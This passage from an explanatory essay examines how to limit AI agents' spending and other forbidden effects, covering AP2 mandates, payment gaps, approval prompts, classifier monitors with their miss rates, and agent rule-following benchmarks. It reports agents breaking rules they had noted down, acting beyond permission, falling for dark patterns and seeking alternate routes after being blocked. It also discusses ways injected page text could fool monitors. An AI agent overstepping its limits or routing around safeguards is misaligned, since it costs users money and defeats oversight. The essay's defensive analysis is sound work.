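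For now, some shops may refuse purchases that the user has approved. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that retailers whose defences stop automated orders now have to tell wanted agents from unwanted ones. OpenAI has asked shops to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for checking signed requests from automated programs. Other companies block agents on purpose. Constantin reports that United Airlines will stop them from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform. These refusals protect the companies' interests but don't limit what the agent spends elsewhere.

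### Open and closed mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a technical standard for showing shops and payment companies what a user has authorised an agent to buy. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out two kinds of mandate, one for the purchase and one for the payment. Either kind can be open, setting limits in advance, or closed, covering one exact purchase.

| | Open | Closed | Who verifies it |
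|---|---|---|---|
| **Checkout mandate** | The shops and items the user permits | One exact basket, as signed by the shop | The shop |
| **Payment mandate** | Limits such as a maximum amount, permitted payees and permitted cards | One exact amount, payee and card | The credential provider, the card network and the shop's payment processor |

The credential provider is the company that supplies the payment details, such as a wallet. If the user is present, they approve the closed mandates directly, much as in ChatGPT Wallet. If the user wants the agent to buy the printer alone, the process has more steps:

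1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The user sees and approves them on a screen that AP2 calls a trusted surface, which no language model may operate.
2. The agent fills a basket, and the shop sends back a signed description of it.
3. The agent prepares closed mandates for that basket and signs them with its own digital key, which the open mandates name. The closed mandates contain a digital fingerprint of the basket, so they don't fit any other.
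4. The credential provider compares the closed payment mandate with the limits in the open one. If everything fits, it releases the payment details.
5. The shop makes the same comparison for the checkout mandates, then takes the payment through its processor.

AP2 treats a language-model agent as a potential attacker, so it requires every party to run its checks in ordinary code. An agent that has followed a malicious instruction can still request a forbidden payment, but it can't persuade the credential provider to ignore the limit.

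The user has to trust whoever signs the open mandates. AP2 lets approved agent providers sign them. When one does, the shop and the credential provider rely on that company to have obtained the user's consent.

### One mandate and three purchases

AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes a sample open mandate that sets a maximum of $200, permits one merchant and expires one hour after it is issued. The agent presents a closed mandate for $199 at that merchant 13 seconds later, which is within all three limits.

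Suppose a user sets the same limits for the printer. The table shows three purchases the agent might attempt, each assuming the mandate has not been used before.

| Attempted purchase | At most $200? | Permitted shop? | Within the hour? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $199 printer from the permitted shop, after ten minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| The same printer with a $30 warranty, after 20 minutes | No, $229 | Yes | Yes | Refused |
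| A $149 printer from another shop, after two hours | Yes | No | No | Refused |

The payment mandate limits each payment to $200, however many shops the agent can open, but it doesn't prevent every unwanted purchase below that amount. If the printer cost $165, the shop could add the $30 warranty and the $195 total would pass. The user needs the checkout mandate to prevent that. According to AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, an open checkout mandate can limit the items as well as the merchants. One that permitted only a printer would exclude the warranty, as long as the shop listed it separately.

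The $200 maximum also doesn't limit the total if the agent manages to use the mandate more than once. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless its previous attempt was rejected, but this rule depends on the agent obeying it, and AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker. A careful credential provider would therefore keep its own record of the mandates it has already accepted. For repeated purchases, such as monthly toner, the user can set a total budget and a maximum number of payments, and the verifier has to keep count.

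Small errors in a mandate can be expensive. AP2 defines the maximum amount in cents, so the sample gives $200 as 20000. But another example in the same document gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one company's software wrote the limit in cents and another's read it in dollars, a $200 limit would become $20,000.

### Merchant category codes

A user may want to limit what kinds of things the agent buys as well as how much it spends. Card payments include a merchant category code, a four-digit number for the merchant's line of business. Levchenko and colleagues give 5912 as the code for pharmacies and 5734 for computer software shops. The user's bank sees the code when it decides whether to approve a payment, so it can refuse whole categories. A company could, for example, give its agent a card that works only at software shops.

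These codes have two advantages over the labels that security companies give websites. Every card payment includes one, so the rule covers even small shops that nobody has labelled. Visa also fines banks substantially when it finds merchants with the wrong code, so banks have a reason to assign codes accurately. Even among the spam-advertised shops, all the software purchases and 85% of the pharmacy purchases had the correct code. But several purchases from one small pharmacy program had the code for electronics shops.

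Even correct merchant codes wouldn't stop the agent from buying a printer. If the user blocks electronics shops, the agent can order one from a stationer, a supermarket or a department store, because the code describes the merchant's main business, not the item being bought. Blocking categories on a card can therefore fail for the same reason as blocking categories of websites, where the label describes the site rather than what the agent does there.

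Blocking supermarkets and department stores as well would stop the agent from buying groceries. A user who wants to prevent all spending doesn't need to block categories, because a spending limit of zero covers every merchant.

A list of permitted codes works better than a list of blocked ones because the bank refuses any code the user didn't think to include. The agent can still buy anything the permitted merchants sell, so the list works best with a limit on the amount. A limit on items, as in an open checkout mandate, comes closer to what the user means, but the verifier then has to rely on the shop's description of what it sells.

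### Payments that never reach the limit

A limit on the agent's token covers only what the agent buys with that token. The user's bank applies a limit on the card behind the token to every charge, including charges made outside the wallet.

| How the agent pays | Limit on the agent's token | Limit on the card itself |
|---|---|---|
| With the token | Applies | Applies |
| With the same card, stored at a shop | Doesn't apply | Applies |
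| With store credit or a gift balance | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| By invoice | Doesn't apply when the agent orders | Applies only if someone later pays the invoice with the card |
| With a colleague's money | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| With digital currency from a separate wallet | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

Stored cards are probably the most common gap. At a shop that has the user's card on file, the agent can order without requesting a token from the wallet. The user then sees no approval screen, even though the wallet is working as OpenAI describes.

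Store credit goes around both limits, just as the gift balance avoided the card and the processors in the earlier example.

A payment limit may take effect too late when a company orders on credit and is invoiced later. The supplier may deliver the printer weeks before anyone pays for it, and by then the company owes the money. The limit could stop the transfer but not cancel the debt. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that Visa and OpenAI may eventually extend their system to business invoices. The company could then check the payment, but it would still need a separate limit on what the agent may order.

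If the agent asks a colleague to buy the printer, the colleague's bank decides whether to approve the payment, and it has no information about the limits on the agent. A company that issues all its employees' cards could at least cap each one, so that a mistaken request can't cost more than the colleague's limit.

Digital currencies may avoid banks and card networks altogether. Fortune (2026) quotes an executive of MoonPay, a payments company, who says its PayBox wallet for agents offers "your own money, on open rails" and can reach services that larger companies' products can't. A limit on the user's bank card doesn't affect money already in such a wallet, so the wallet would need its own limit. Fortune also notes that it is unclear how PayBox will deal with mistaken or fraudulent purchases.

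Better standards could close some of these gaps. Stripe plans for its wallet for agents to support stablecoins, which are digital currencies meant to hold a fixed value. AP2 can work with any means of payment. But a mandate limits a payment only if someone checks the mandate before the money moves, and an ordinary shop that accepts cards will take an order without one.

### Checking every payment

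The table of gaps illustrates another of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles, complete mediation, which requires a system to check every use of a right. A payment limit meets this requirement only if the agent cannot spend the user's money without passing the check. ChatGPT Wallet requires a security check for every purchase made with the wallet, but the agent could avoid that check if it had another way to pay.

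Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check instead of repeating it. A stored card raises a similar problem, because the shop treats the user's agreement to store the card as covering every later order from the account. Nobody checks whether the user wants the printer, though the bank still checks whether there is enough money.

To meet the condition, a user could combine a signed-out browser profile with either a wallet that requires approval or a separate card with a low limit. With a card limited to $200 in total, a mistake or attack could cost at most $200, as long as the agent can't order on credit or ask someone else to pay. Unlike a limit on the user's main card, a limit on a separate card doesn't restrict the user's own purchases.

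Blocking the invoice agent's payments takes a little more work because the agent has to stay signed in to its three suppliers' sites. The user could remove the stored cards from those accounts, use up any store credit and ask the suppliers not to accept orders on credit. The agent could still press "order", but the supplier would have no way to charge for it.

Somebody still has to get this list right, but it covers the ways the user can pay, and most people have only a few of those. The list changes when the user opens an account or saves a card, which the user knows about, and new shops don't affect it.

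### Deleting, publishing and disclosing

Spending can be limited at a few points because banks and shops keep records of who has how much money. The agent can request a payment in countless places, but the money moves only when one of these few record-keepers changes a balance. Other forbidden effects share this feature to different degrees.

Deletion can be limited in a similar way. Whether the agent deletes a company's file through a web page, an app or a command, the request goes to the service that stores the file. That service can block the deletion or keep a copy for a month. It also has to keep earlier versions, because replacing a file's contents does as much damage as deleting it. As with payments, the protection holds only if the agent can't turn it off and no copy stored elsewhere matters.

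If a company doesn't want an agent to publish anything in the company's name, it can control its few official accounts and require a person to approve each post before it goes out. But if it wants to keep a particular document from becoming public, controlling those accounts isn't enough, because the agent could also post the document on a forum, a review page or in a comment box. Blocking the category "social media" would leave many of these open.

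Disclosure is the hardest of the three to limit, because information can be copied. A $199 payment has to go through the user's bank, but an agent can reveal the user's salary to any recipient through an email, a web form or even a search query. The most reliable limit is to keep the payslip out of the agent's reach, since the agent has to read the salary before it can reveal it. If the task requires the payslip, whoever checks the agent's messages has to recognise the salary in them, even when the agent has rounded it or described it in words.

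## Who recognises the forbidden effect

A rule such as "spend no money" covers every shop and form, including ones nobody has thought of. But it stops a step only if the user, the agent, or a separate AI model that reviews the agent's actions recognises beforehand that the step will cost money. A check for the user's salary in outgoing messages likewise depends on recognising the salary.

A free trial is a hard test for all three because the user pays nothing when it starts. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, describe a typical pop-up on a shopping site that offers 30 days of premium membership. A prominent blue button accepts the trial, which eventually charges the card on file, and a small "x" closes the pop-up. Suppose a user has told an agent never to buy anything, and the agent meets this pop-up while comparing printers.

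### Approval by the user

An approval prompt pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses its next step. Anthropic has Claude in Chrome ask again before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation, even on a site where the user has permanently allowed it to act. Accepting a trial with a stored card may involve none of these actions.

A prompt shows the step but may not show its consequence. If it displays only that the agent wants to click "Continue", the user has to look at the page to learn about any charge. "Start a trial that costs $15 a month from January" would be much more useful, but the software could write that only if something had already recognised that the click leads to a payment.

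The best recent evidence on how carefully people read permission prompts comes from programming. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts in Claude Code. Most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that people are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

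The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing prompts with an automatic check. But the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit, and an agent comparing printers could easily produce 50 prompts.

Asking users to approve fewer, larger decisions may work better. When Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time, although this may be because the plan is poor rather than dangerous.

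Users who read every prompt can still be deceived. *DECEPTICON* (2025) reports that 31% of the people in its study fell for dark patterns, which are designs meant to mislead, such as the trial's two unequal buttons. A user who sees only a prompt about the click has less information than someone looking at the page.

The permission prompt may also never appear. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. The Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", sometimes acted without asking, for example to create an email draft. Only blocking the tool completely prevented this. Codex had a similar automatic reviewer, but it was off by default and users could see the setting.

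### A classifier that checks each action

In Claude in Chrome's automatic mode, a classifier, here a separate AI model, compares each action with what the user originally asked for and blocks it if the two don't match. Anthropic uses the same mechanism in Claude Code, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that version in detail:

1. Ordinary software lets through actions that can do little harm, such as reading a file.
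2. For anything else, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking.
3. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier considers the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the refusal and the reason for it.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous, or the content the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

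The permission checker's measured error rate depends heavily on what it has to catch. The highest rate comes from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on requests that left the limits of the user's permission unclear. The table shows only the Claude Code results.

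| Tested by | What the classifier had to catch | Share it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond what its staff had authorised | 17% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Apollo Research for Anthropic, August 2026 | Artificial attacks inserted into coding sessions | 12%, then 7% after improvements |
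| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | 24 actions outside the scope of an unclear request | 54% |

The classifier rarely gets in the way of ordinary work. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions by Anthropic's staff. It also did well against prompt injection. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic had commissioned, tried 72 attacks ten times each on agents with browser tools. None succeeded against three Claude models in automatic mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic reviewer. (OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.)

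The 17% figure is the most relevant to an agent that spends money by mistake, though it rests on only 52 cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

Yang and colleagues found a different cause. In one of their tasks, a user asks for the deletion of old experiment files without saying whose. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approves. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The checkers missed between 67% and 92% of forbidden actions, depending on the product. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests and submitted the same actions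 again, the checkers missed between 8% and 26%, and they also blocked fewer permitted actions.

This is encouraging for a user who wants to prevent spending, because "never buy anything" is much easier to state than who owns every file. But the classifier also needs information about what the action does. Some tasks involved cancelling computing jobs with a command that contained only a job number. Even with the rule stated, checkers missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations when they weren't given what the agent had read, compared with 4% when they were.

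A click on "Continue", much like a job number, doesn't show what it will do. If the classifier in Chrome doesn't read the page either, it may have no way to detect that the button starts a trial. Letting it read the page would help, but a dishonest shop could then write text meant to make the click look harmless.

A classifier that correctly identifies the offer might still approve it. Codex's reviewer rates both how far the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run with the rules stated, it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. Its explanations for 15 of them mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible. A trial that costs nothing today and can be cancelled fits that description.

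### After a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action in Chrome, Claude "looks for a safer way to finish the task" or asks the user, according to Anthropic. In Claude Code, the refusal includes an instruction to find a safer path and not to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops and turns to the user, or ends the task if no user is available.

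Looking for a safer way to do something is right when the objection is to the method. Anthropic describes a case where a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. A narrower role gives the user the access they wanted without the danger.

When the objection is to the effect, the same instruction can lead the agent to substitute another action with that effect. If the classifier refuses a bank transfer because the user has forbidden spending, paying the invoice by card is no safer, and neither is starting a trial at a different shop. The agent should finish the parts of the task that cost nothing and report the rest. To do this, it needs to know that the objection is to the effect, which it can't learn from a refusal that names only the blocked action.

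Vardanyan tells his browser agent never to repeat a failed action and to try a "fundamentally different approach". If the software reports a deliberate block as an ordinary failure, that advice could also lead the agent to find another way to do what was blocked.

An automatic classifier has an advantage over a list of sites because it also checks what the agent tries instead. In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the second attempt and prompted the user for a decision.

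Each new attempt is also another chance for a mistake, though. Suppose an agent makes up to three forbidden attempts, and the classifier misses each with probability 0.17, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 0.43, or 43%.

The classifier probably treats similar attempts similarly, so the true figure may be lower. But a limit of three refusals seems generous when the agent keeps trying to spend money after the first.

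### The agent's own judgement

The agent can best recognise the trial because it has read the page, including any small print, and has the user's instruction. Claude in Chrome's rules cover part of the case, since Anthropic prohibits making purchases and creating accounts. If the trial is added to an account the user already has, only the ban on purchases could apply, and the agent has to decide whether accepting a free trial counts as a purchase.

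Older agents often failed at this kind of decision. Ersoy and colleagues tested six web agents on imitation shops and other sites, and found that the agents fell for a dark pattern 41% of the time when a page contained just one. That average covers 14 designs, including cookie banners, so it isn't the rate for free trials. The two most susceptible agents, at 72% and 69%, were also among the best at completing their tasks, apparently because they cleared pop-ups quickly. Step-by-step instructions for avoiding a particular trick reduced susceptibility by only about 32% on average. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

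Other researchers test whether agents can finish a task without breaking a stated policy. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) gave three open web agents 375 tasks in business applications, with policies such as asking before deleting a record, in *ST-WebAgentBench*, a benchmark they have since updated. The agents completed 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% without a violation. The rate of completion without a violation was 18.2% for tasks with one policy and 7.1% for those with five or more, so a single rule against spending should be easier to follow than a long list of policies.

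An agent can also obey rules by achieving very little. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which covers business software, Nemotron Super 3 120B obeyed the prohibitions in 95.2% of the tasks that had them. That was the highest rate among the 16 models, but the model ranked 14th overall.

Agents break a rule much less often when the user states it in the request than when it appears in an internal document. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (*Unfinished-Bench*, 2026) put 12 open models in simulated workplaces where they could finish a task only by breaking a rule. In one scenario, a payment lacked a required second signature. When the rule was in an internal document, the models broke it in 32.2% of runs on average, and in 43.6% when the researchers also pressed them to keep working until they had finished. When the user stated the same rule in the request, the figures were 4.7% and 8.5%.

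In 98.3% of the violations under pressure, the rule in the document had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of a sample of 98 such runs, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. So an agent may recognise a forbidden effect and cause it anyway. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the document rules, while gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. The user in the trial example should put the ban on buying in the request itself and choose the model carefully.

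Shopping adds another difficulty because people disagree about how much an agent may do alone. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, asked 15 people to imagine being particular shoppers and decide whether an agent should buy an item, ask first or leave it. The 16 models tested went further than these people would have allowed. Some bought items even after reporting that important product information was missing. The researchers had told the models that the user didn't want unnecessary interruptions, which must have encouraged this.

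After seeing 30 to 40 of one person's decisions, a simple program could correctly predict about 79% of their other decisions, more than any combination of model and instructions the researchers tried. But decisions about clothes didn't help it predict decisions about hotels, so the program might not help with a kind of offer the person had never judged.

### Whether a rule's purpose carries over

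A developer can't train an agent on every kind of offer, so the agent has to generalise the purpose of "don't buy anything" from ordinary purchases to trials, hotel guarantees and new kinds of offer. Two 2026 publications from Anthropic give different impressions of how likely it is to do so.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues report experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour almost to zero in a test built on fictional dilemmas. Giving advice is different from acting, so the model seems to have learned something general. Training on documents about Claude's constitution helped too, as did stories about AI systems that behave well. Training a model on cases resembling the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits.

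Jack Lindsey is much less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues show that some training carries over, and Lindsey describes what often happens. Together they suggest that a developer should explain why users forbid spending, instead of only collecting examples of forbidden purchases, and shouldn't assume the explanation has worked. Neither publication covers free trials, but a developer could leave them out of the training and then test whether the agent declines them.

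A user can give the agent the broader rule against committing them to any payment, now or later, without waiting for better training. The agent then only needs to recognise when the small print would commit the user to one.

### Limits in code or judgement

Vardanyan's best argument for enforcing limits outside the model is that even a 1% failure rate is too high for an agent signed in to someone's bank and email. The agent could do too much damage, and an attacker can keep trying until something works. He also objects to classifiers, because they read the same untrusted pages as the agent and an attacker can fool both. Anthropic's design partly answers this objection by not showing the classifier what the agent has read, but then the classifier can't see the trial's terms either.

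He prefers ordinary code. His example blocks clicks on anything labelled with words such as "refund", "delete" or "transfer" unless the user confirms. No hidden instruction can override that block. But a list of forbidden words misses cases, just as a list of forbidden sites does. A button labelled "Continue with a free trial" contains none of the words he lists, and if he added "trial", the next shop's button might be labelled "Get started".

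The best argument for judgement is that people can't write most of what they mean as a fixed check. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that programmers write for Claude Code with the product's built-in controls. An automatic count matched 16.6% of the rules to a control, and the researchers' own labelling suggested this figure was too high. A rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which a control based on file names and commands can't determine. Whether a button commits the user to a payment likewise depends on what the page means. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found none that combined little work for the user, formally defined rules and enforcement by predictable code.

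*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for both sides. The researchers work for Wajo, which makes the assistant they tested, and they ran it in a simulated world of shops and people. When a booking brought a new fee, a model with only basic instructions accepted it and told the user afterwards. With Wajo's fuller instructions and tools, the assistant asked first. Better judgement accounted for most of the improvement, since those additions alone raised the share of test runs with no breach of trust from 59–75%, depending on the model, to 88%.

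Adding checks on the assistant's actions raised the figure to 94%. The assistant still tried to send many of the same unapproved emails, but the checks held them until the user answered. When no check applied, such as when someone proposed a meeting, the assistant committed the user as readily as before. The checks also sometimes removed details that the user had asked the assistant to share.

Code is most reliable when it can block an effect without having to recognise the route to it. A one-time card would probably stop the trial's charge even if the user, the classifier and the agent all treated the trial as a gift. But the user would still owe the money, and only someone who understood the offer on the first day could have prevented that.
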